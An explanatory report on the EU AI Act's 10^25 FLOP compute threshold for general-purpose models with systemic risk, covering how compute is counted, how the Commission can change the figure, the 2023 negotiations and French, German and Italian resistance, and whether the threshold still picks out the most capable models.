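# Changing the EU AI Act's thresholds after adoption: procedure and resistance from France and other member states

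## What do the AI Act's thresholds decide?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended and adopted it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If training an AI model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), the Act presumes that the model ranks with the most advanced ones, and its developer takes on the law's strictest duties for models. Negotiators agreed on this threshold in 2023. The Commission can change it without a new law, so a government that wants it raised or lowered is making a fairly modest request.

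### Systems and models

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It bases the rules for systems on the risks they pose and the rules for models on their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide that Parliament's researchers keep up to date. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications. A model is the trained component inside it, and becomes a system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Many systems from different firms can contain the same model.

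The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since December 2026, the generation of non-consensual sexual images. The next level, high-risk uses, includes scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan and guiding a surgical robot. Some uses count as high-risk because the AI is a safety component of a product, others because they appear in Annex III, the Act's high-risk list, which covers eight areas such as education and law enforcement. At the third level, chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties. All other systems face no requirements, and the Commission puts these at 85% of AI systems, based on an estimate from the time of the original proposal. The amount of computing behind a system does not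 affect its risk level, so a CV-sorting program is high-risk even if it is small enough to run on a laptop.

That approach does not work for a general-purpose AI model, which has no single use to judge. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many systems. The term covers most of what people in 2023 called foundation models. The legal definition contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training used 10^24 operations, because it performs only one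 task.

### The two tiers of models

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, sets four basic duties for every provider. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties.

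The upper tier is for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risks, in the Act's sense, are specific to the most capable models and can spread widely, with effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers in this tier keep the basic duties and take on four more:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
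- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from the model's development, release or use.
- They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay.
- They must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

The open-source exemption ends at the same threshold, so a developer whose open model crosses it takes on the four additional duties and loses the relief from the basic ones.

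Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

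Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Banned uses of AI systems carry higher fines of up to 7% or €35 million, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine is the same for model providers above and below the compute threshold, but those above it have more duties that they can breach. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and require a provider to take it off the market.

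### Counting the operations

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model as equivalent to these by an individual decision. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act uses compute as a proxy and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

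Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, that go into training a model. It measures the whole amount of work. Faster chips shorten the job without changing the total. For many large language models a simple formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training text. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, which gives the formula's factor of six. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

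A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes an estimated 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text takes an estimated 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just over it. The two models might perform very similarly, yet only the larger one falls under the presumption.

A provider may also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed it achieves. The Commission assumes that the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

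Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. That margin is wider than the gap between the two models above. With an estimate of 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the provider of the smaller model could in good faith report a number below the threshold when the true figure was above it.

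The legal count is cumulative. It includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the computing used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model produces) if the data stay private, including samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a parent model from which a smaller model learns (distillation). The smaller model in the example would cross the threshold with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, about 12% on top of its main run.

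*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing for large training runs well in advance, so the duty to notify can arise before training begins. The provider may contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses none, but the upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers this. The Commission expects neither notification nor the extra safety work for a model below the threshold unless it has designated that model.

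### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. It is also the sole enforcer of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, acting through a department called the AI Office, while national authorities police most AI systems. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance.

New laws need the consent of two other institutions, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. EU citizens directly elect the members of the Parliament. Ministers represent the governments of the member states in the Council, which is where France or Germany has a formal vote.

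Every member state also has representatives on the AI Board, which discusses draft guidelines and draft delegated acts, according to the European Commission, and met for the tenth time on 18 November 2026. Governments can use the board to comment on drafts early, but it only advises on how to apply the Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose systemic risk. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), ten months after the model duties began to apply.

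### Laws, delegated acts, implementing acts and guidelines

The legal form of a change determines who can stop it. The AI Act is a regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. Amending it normally takes another law, which the Commission must propose and Parliament and the Council must both accept.

A law can allow the Commission to supplement it or amend its non-essential parts through a delegated act, a binding measure with a shorter procedure than an ordinary law. According to the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*, the Commission must first consult experts from each member state. After it adopts the act, Parliament and Council have two months, which they can extend, to examine it. The act enters into force unless one of them objects, whereas an ordinary law needs both to approve it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Article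 51 places the compute threshold under this procedure.

An implementing act sets uniform details for applying a law but cannot alter the law itself. A committee of national experts usually gives an opinion on the draft before it is adopted. The AI Act calls for such acts on, for instance, the procedure for fining model providers.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies. They explain how the Commission reads the law and intends to enforce it, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the law authoritatively. The 10^23 compute figure, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, appears only in guidelines. The Commission changed it between the consultation in spring 2025 and the final text that July, and Parliament and Council had no power to object. The 10^25 figure is in the law itself, so the Commission cannot change it by rewriting its guidelines.

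### When the model rules apply

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Until that summer, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring the duties at stake in disputes over which models belonged in the upper tier.

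The Digital Omnibus on AI of 2026, the first law to amend the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the 10^25 threshold.

### Raising or lowering the number

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the model with 120 billion parameters from the presumption, along with any other model between the old figure and the new one. Each would drop back to the basic duties unless the Commission designated it individually. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 would bring the model with 100 billion parameters into the upper tier as well, and its provider would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

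## How was the 10^25 threshold agreed, and what did France oppose?

Negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 in the first week of December 2023. The draft from eight days earlier had contained a figure of 10^26. In November, France, Germany and Italy had opposed any binding rules for models, which would have made a threshold unnecessary.

### From no model rules to rules for every model

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained nothing on general-purpose AI. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, traced how the Council changed the proposal under successive presidencies, the six-month terms in which member states take turns chairing its meetings. Slovenia added an article that kept general-purpose AI outside the law until someone put it to a use the law covered. France, which chaired next in early 2022, went further by proposing certain duties for general-purpose AI that might serve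 as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI meet all the high-risk requirements.

The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, so France had shaped and accepted binding rules for general-purpose AI a year before the dispute. But those rules depended on use. They applied to a system if it might be used to sort job applicants or help the police, regardless of how capable the underlying model was. France could therefore claim some consistency when it later argued for regulating uses.

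OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before the Council voted, and Parliament had six more months to respond. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 introduced the term "foundation model" and set duties for all such models, whatever their risk category. Developers would have had to register a model in an EU database before releasing it, according to Inside Privacy, and developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The text had no upper tier, so a start-up's foundation model would have faced the same duties as GPT-4.

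### The Spanish presidency's three tiers

Trilogues, the closed-door talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a final text, began on the day of Parliament's vote. Spain, which held the Council presidency from July, set out its plan for models in a note to the member states' ambassadors dated 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

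Spain proposed transparency duties for all foundation models and a stricter set for "very capable" ones, including tests by outside experts before release and independent audits afterwards. A third set would apply to general-purpose systems used at scale, provisionally defined as those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

The presidency used "very capable" to mean models with capabilities beyond the current state of the art, which people might not yet fully understand. Nobody had reliable tools to predict or measure such capabilities, so it chose training compute, a proxy that researchers were already using. It suggested basing the threshold on the compute expected of the best models due in 2024 and 2025, so that the Act would cover the most advanced models when it took effect. It acknowledged that this method was weak because the research was very recent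 and the calculations covered only large language models.

The power to update the number follows from the same reasoning. As developers find more efficient ways to train, they need less compute to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss models it was meant to include. Spain wanted the Commission to adopt better measuring methods as they appeared and adjust the number. It also wanted to let developers above the threshold argue that their models were not very capable, and to let the future AI Office place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier in exceptional cases. Both ideas were included in the final Act.

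### What companies said against counting compute

Companies soon objected. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms, accepted tiers but rejected compute as the way to define them. The signatories argued that training compute had no bearing on a model's risk, that the threshold would need constant updating and that companies could easily get around it. They also denied any correlation between compute and capabilities, which was an overstatement, and confused the total number of operations with operations per second.

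Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from the same month, contains a more careful version of this argument. Google granted that larger models were generally more capable, but only as long as the architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same, and developers kept changing all three. It pointed to small models that performed surprisingly well, such as Mistral 7B, and to models distilled from larger ones. It also gave a hypothetical example of two models trained with equal compute, which the threshold would treat alike even though one had carefully checked data and continuous safety testing and the other had neither.

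That example shows that compute is a poor measure of risk. But Spain wanted the threshold to select which models to examine, and the examination would then separate careful developers from careless ones. Google preferred to classify models by their benchmark results, much as regulators judge cars by crash tests rather than by how they were built. It conceded in the same paper that suitable benchmarks were not yet established, which was Spain's own reason for falling back on compute.

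Google had a stronger case against counting users. A developer learns how many users a system has only after release, the number fluctuates, and a system with few users can still do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors.

Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories proposed that a developer's duties should depend on whether its model was open. Every developer would have to document its model, test it internally and cooperate with the authorities. Those who published the model and its risk documentation would have no further duties, while developers of closed models would also face outside testing and regular audits. All of these duties would have been binding, and some were stricter than anything in the final Act.

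### The breakdown in November

After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal on tiers seemed close. Parliament had dropped its demand for identical rules for all foundation models, and Spain circulated a draft on 5 November. According to Taylor Wessing, the main dispute at that point was over who would define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do so through secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself, where it would have a say in them.

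On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's working party on telecommunications, several governments, most prominently France, Germany and Italy, spoke against any rules for foundation models. The next day, Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting with the Council. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, confirmed the walkout on the record to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that at that moment he would have put the law's chances of passing at 10% at most. IAPP named France and Germany as the leaders of the opposition.

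On 15 November, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, described a possible compromise that would leave the model rules out of the text and have them set later through a future AI body and implementing acts. He added that he did not want to delegate the matter this way.

### The non-paper of 18 November

Three days later, France, Germany and Italy set out their position in a non-paper, an informal document that governments use to propose ideas without officially committing to them. Several news outlets obtained it, and their accounts agree on the main points.

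Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the fullest account, reports that the three governments saw the risk in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself. They therefore wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems and their uses, and to leave foundation models to a code of conduct. Under this approach, the Act could cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Fortune, 2023).

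The governments called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation". It would draw on principles that the G7 countries had just agreed in their Hiroshima process on AI, and its central tool was the model card, a published data sheet on a model. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which drew on reports by Reuters and Euractiv, described the cards as covering a model's capabilities and limitations. Agence Europe also listed intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European governance body would write guidelines for the cards, check how developers applied them, and publicize any suspected violations.

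According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), the three governments would have introduced sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of the failures and their impact. A developer that published a misleading model card in the first years would have risked bad publicity but no fine.

The Decoder reported that companies could choose whether to sign up and that the code would bind only those that did, which is hard to reconcile with the word "mandatory". Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory when nobody could enforce it. However, Table.Media, a German news service that had also seen the paper, reported that the governments meant self-regulation for an interim period, as an alternative to untested norms. If so, they were asking for time,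 and a binding regime might have followed once regulators understood the technology better.

The governments also opposed an earlier idea that a code should bind only the largest providers, most of them American. They feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less, so they wanted one code for everyone. This argument is unusual, since thresholds are usually defended on the grounds that they spare small firms.

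### Why the three governments took this position

Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, publicly made the economic argument that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology if it wanted to be among the leaders in AI. According to Fortune, his government was also an enthusiastic supporter of Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. The company had recently secured a $500 million funding commitment.

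France's case centred on Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued since early October that a model is a tool, almost like a programming language, and that people who build applications with it should be responsible for the safety of those applications, as Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported. In a statement of 16 November that the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch said that governments ban malware written in C but not C itself. He argued that foundation models were only a more abstract way of programming a computer and that nothing about them justified different treatment.

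The analogy works for duties that concern what someone does with a model, but less well for properties the model already has when it leaves the developer. A programming language does nothing until a programmer writes something in it, whereas a trained model may already be able to explain how to attack a network. A firm that builds an app on the model did not choose its training data and may be unable to inspect it.

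Press accounts name no Italian company behind Rome's position, which rested on the arguments in the joint paper.

The companies' public statements are on record, but their private influence is harder to establish. Taylor Wessing and Bareis both wrote that the governments acted under pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Fortune reported that Cédric O led Mistral's lobbying. O had been France's digital minister until 2022, was close to President Emmanuel Macron and held a stake in the start-up as a co-founding adviser. This makes influence likely but doesn't show who persuaded whom. Aleph Alpha's public position is some evidence against this influence, because the statement it signed in October accepted binding duties for every foundation model, while the German government's position three weeks later was more permissive.

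The stricter tier was no immediate danger to Mistral, whose only model at the time had 7 billion parameters. By the usual formula for dense models, a model of that size would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, 16 times the 15 trillion in the worked example above. Mistral had more to fear from the duties for all models, and from reaching the threshold later if it succeeded in building the much larger models it planned.

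### Replies to the non-paper

An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". The Spanish presidency thanked the three governments and continued negotiating. Spain's secretary of state for AI, Carme Artigas, was willing to change the model rules as long as the transparency duties stayed, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations around foundational models continue* (2023). Spain had little choice because the three largest member states opposed statutory rules on models, which left no qualified majority for them in the Council, according to Table.Media.

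Industry was divided. Kelly reported in *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* that DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, welcomed the paper. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Most small technology companies build on models that others have trained. If the law puts duties only on applications, these companies are responsible for a component they cannot inspect. Bareis made the same point about public agencies. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, traces the problem to product safety law, which judges a product against its intended purpose. A foundation model has countless purposes, many of which its developer did not foresee.

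The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) disputed the premise that models are not products, pointing out that companies such as OpenAI already charged for access to theirs. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure".

Stanford CRFM (2023), from the university's centre for research on foundation models, assessed a list of proposed disclosures one by one and judged that most would cost developers very little, because they already had the information. A few, such as describing data sources, would carry some cost. These were informal judgements that excluded lawyers' fees. The researchers could not estimate the cost of the upper-tier duties, but they expected it to be small compared with the cost of building an upper-tier model. They asked developers who complained of the burden to say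 which requirements they meant, and the non-paper, as reported, did not list any.

The Stanford researchers also disagreed with the presidency about basing the threshold on compute. They wanted the stricter tier to depend on a model's demonstrated impact on society, measured for instance by the number of applications built on it. They also wanted to give regulators more discretion by letting the AI Office set the threshold and change it quickly. Google, which also objected to compute, asked for voluntary codes instead.

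### The December compromise

The Commission had put forward a compromise on 19 November, a day after the non-paper. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and adopted the governments' proposal for model cards. Codes of practice would spell out the duties, and the compromise mentioned no sanctions. It kept two tiers. Models with systemic risk would carry extra duties, and compute would initially determine which models those were.

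Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that negotiators still had no agreement when they parted on 27 November. The next day, the presidency sent governments a full legal text in another Council of the European Union note. A revised version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), followed on 6 December, the day of the final trilogue. Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces the agreed wording of what later became Article 51.

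| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Level expected of the best models of 2024/25 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| What counts | Compute used for training | Compute used for training | Cumulative compute used for training | Cumulative compute used for training |
| 10,000 business users | Possible trigger for a separate tier of systems | Second automatic trigger for models | One criterion for individual designation | No automatic trigger |
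| Changes to the threshold | Updates linked to implementing acts | Implementing acts | Delegated acts, at the Commission's discretion | Delegated acts, which the Commission "shall adopt" when necessary |

A threshold of 10^26 operations would probably have left the upper tier empty. GPT-4 was the largest model whose training compute outsiders had tried to estimate with any confidence, and the research group Epoch AI put it at about 2 × 10^25, which placed it above the 10^25 threshold. President Biden's executive order of 30 October used the higher figure, requiring American developers to report on models above 10^26. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), published days after the deal, named GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others as the only models thought to exceed 10^25.

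No draft contains a reason for the tenfold reduction. The October note comes closest, since a threshold meant to capture the best models of 2024 and 2025 could hardly be set above all the models known in late 2023. On 11 December, Commission officials told journalists that they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. They denied writing the rules with particular companies in mind and left developers to work out whether they were covered. So 10^25 appears to be a judgement about which models belonged in the tier at the time, and nobody had found that models become dangerous at that point.

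Although the compute threshold changed to cover more models, the rule on business users became less strict. Under the November draft, a model of modest size would have entered the upper tier automatically once 10,000 European businesses had registered to use it. A successful European developer might well have reached that number long before it could afford a training run of 10^25 operations. The December draft moved business users to an annex of criteria that the Commission weighs when it designates a model individually. The other criteria include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its autonomy.

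The duties also changed. In November, every developer would have had to evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods. By 6 December, that duty applied only to the upper tier, and adversarial testing had been added to that tier's duties. Developers below the threshold kept documentation and copyright duties, but most of these did not apply to open-source models. Mistral, which had released its model openly, stood to benefit from both changes.

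The Council and Parliament also disagreed about how the threshold could be updated. On 28 November the Council presidency told governments that it intended to insist on implementing acts, because these would involve member states more closely, but that it would probably have to concede some cases to Parliament. It listed six disputed provisions, including the power to update the compute threshold, and asked governments which ones they considered critical. Eight days later the draft provided for delegated acts. As a result, new figures would no longer go through a committee of national experts, and Parliament gained the same right to object as the Council. The agreed text also changed the Commission's option to update the threshold into a qualified duty.

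Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed news of a provisional agreement on the model rules on 7 December, and negotiators reached agreement on the whole law on the night of 8 to 9 December. The three governments had won codes of practice, but the underlying duties were binding and the Commission could impose fines.

Criticism now came from those who found the law too narrow. Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks despite being much smaller. The Verfassungsblog article cites this as evidence that models trained with about 10^24 operations also pose serious safety and security risks, which the Act leaves largely to voluntary measures. The release also supports Google's earlier point that efficient training weakens the link between compute and capability,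 but critics of the deal drew the opposite conclusion and asked for more regulation.

### France and the vote of 2 February 2024

Fortune reported that the deal still needed the approval of Parliament and the member states. France did not promise its support. On 11 December, Macron criticised the agreement in a speech in Toulouse. He said Europe could regulate faster and more strictly than its competitors, but it would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Over the following weeks, French officials sought lighter obligations for companies and better protection for trade secrets, which they thought the duty to publish a summary of training content might expose.

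France could not stop the law alone, and it lost its most important ally at the end of January, when Wissing announced that Germany would accept the compromise. Italy also accepted it. Another round of talks was risky for every government that wanted the rest of the Act, because the European elections in June would bring in a new Parliament and might delay the law for a long time.

On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text unanimously. The main source for what France received in return is an unnamed EU diplomatic official, who told Reuters that Paris had dropped its opposition after securing strict conditions. These were to balance transparency against business secrets and to limit the administrative burden on high-risk systems, so that competitive AI models could develop in Europe. The compute threshold stayed at 10^25 and the duties on models remained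 binding. France had therefore moved from rejecting rules for models to bargaining over how the Commission would apply them, but since 2025 it has returned to the threshold itself.

### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

On 26 February, less than four weeks after the vote, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to customers of its Azure cloud service and invest €15 million in the company. On the same day Mistral presented Mistral Large, its most capable model so far, which it did not release openly.

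The news angered members of Parliament who had spent the autumn hearing that strict rules would hand the European market to American companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said the story of European champions had been a front for lobbying by large American technology firms. The Commission said it would examine the deal under competition law.

The timing suggests that the two companies were already talking while governments were deciding on the Act, but it does not show that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. The investment was small beside the roughly €385 million Mistral had raised in December, and a start-up without its own cloud business needs another company's to reach large customers. The deal more clearly weakened the French government's argument that lighter rules for Mistral would reduce Europe's dependence on American technology companies, because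 Mistral was now relying on one of them to distribute its models.

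## Does the threshold still pick out the most capable models?

The threshold picks out the most capable models only loosely. By mid-2025 at least 33 models had probably taken more than the threshold of 10^25 operations to train, and the largest known training run had used about 50 times that amount. Some of the 33 were more than two years old and well behind the best. Developers had also learned to get more capability out of each operation, so a new model below the threshold could match an older one above it. That is a reason to lower the threshold, even though the growth in training compute is a reason to raise it.

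### How many models are above the threshold?

The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI. Its researchers checked recent releases by companies with enough chips for very large training runs, top models in benchmark rankings, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 33 publicly disclosed models that they believed were above the 10^25 threshold, and another 22 that they thought were below it but could not be sure about. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the total at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher.

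Most of the figures behind this count are estimates. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision, usually because it knows the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For many others, it estimated compute from how much models with similar benchmark scores had needed. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. They are on the list because they perform well and their developers have the hardware to train at that scale.

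The number of models in the legal tier may differ from the number on Epoch AI's list. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as one model, even if the provider sells them under different names. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o and o1 separately, but they would be one model in law if they share a pre-training run. Some of the Chinese models on the list may never have been on the EU market. But the legal compute count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which outsiders can't see, and this could push more models over the threshold.

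The 33 models come from only 12 developers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the European Commission's code of practice for the upper tier, wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed a similar number, 5 to 15 providers, would have to follow it. They thought the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed but could soon cover many models besides the most advanced ones, and they urged the Commission to act.

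In April 2026, Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* put the number of "notable" models above the threshold at 12. Twelve days later, the site put it at more than 30. It attributed both figures to Epoch AI and suggested that new releases or revised estimates could explain the increase.

The figure of 12 looks like a partial count or a mistake, since Epoch AI had already listed 33 models the summer before, so "more than 30" is no evidence of a surge. Counting only "notable" models would not explain the lower figure, because nearly every model above the threshold should qualify. Epoch AI calls a model notable if, among other things, it advanced the state of the art, had over a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to develop, and a training run of 10^25 operations costs several times that. The site also reported that frontier training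 compute was growing 44-fold a year, but Epoch AI puts the growth at about fivefold.

### The forecasts so far

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), commissioned a study of the threshold from outside experts, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The study used Epoch AI's data to forecast the number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, its confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. The 33 known models fall within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any count would.

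Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is more useful because it shows what each result depends on. It first projects the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, adjusting for how many developers stay close to the frontier. Finally, it projects how many notable models will appear each year and counts those above a given threshold.

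The median forecast for a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, was about 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The conservative scenario, where investment levels off and the largest computing cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, has about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. The aggressive scenario, with a $1 trillion cluster, has 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. These figures count a model and its later variants as one.

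Growth at the top seems to have been slower than the median forecast. Epoch AI's published estimates put only three models above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Part of the shortfall must come from secrecy, since developers now disclose less about training. But OpenAI did train GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that the company concentrated on post-training, the later phase that refines a model's behaviour and skills. An Epoch AI overview that includes polling data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run.

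The EU tier is still filling up despite slower growth at the top, because many developers are still approaching 10^25 FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### Why a fixed number ages

A threshold set near the largest training runs soon falls well below them. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in about 17 months. The 10^25 threshold was about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute when negotiators agreed on it, and is a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

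Computing also gets cheaper, so ordinary developers can increasingly afford to train models that cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite estimates that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and that the number of operations a dollar buys grows by about 35% a year. At that rate, the same training run would cost about $2.8 million three years later. A company could then enter the upper tier with a model that isn't considered advanced.

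Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so new models with that capability can fall below a fixed threshold. Published estimates of this reduction range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take between about 3.1 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^23 in two years. To keep covering models with that capability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold by a factor of between 3 and 28.

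Some models below the threshold already perform like models above it. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores, it put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

Three other techniques weaken the link between compute and capability:

- **Distillation.** A small model that learns from a large one benefits from the compute spent on its parent, which the legal count leaves out.
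- **Reinforcement learning.** Here a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This compute does count, but a modest amount can add a lot of skill. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite.
- **Computation at the time of use.** A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so it can solve harder problems without any further training. None of this computation counts towards the threshold unless the developer makes it part of training.

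The last two techniques have been important since 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast over the two most recent years as over the previous two. The acceleration came in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the labs' greater focus on reinforcement learning. This timing does not prove that these caused the faster progress, but progress did not depend on ever larger training runs.

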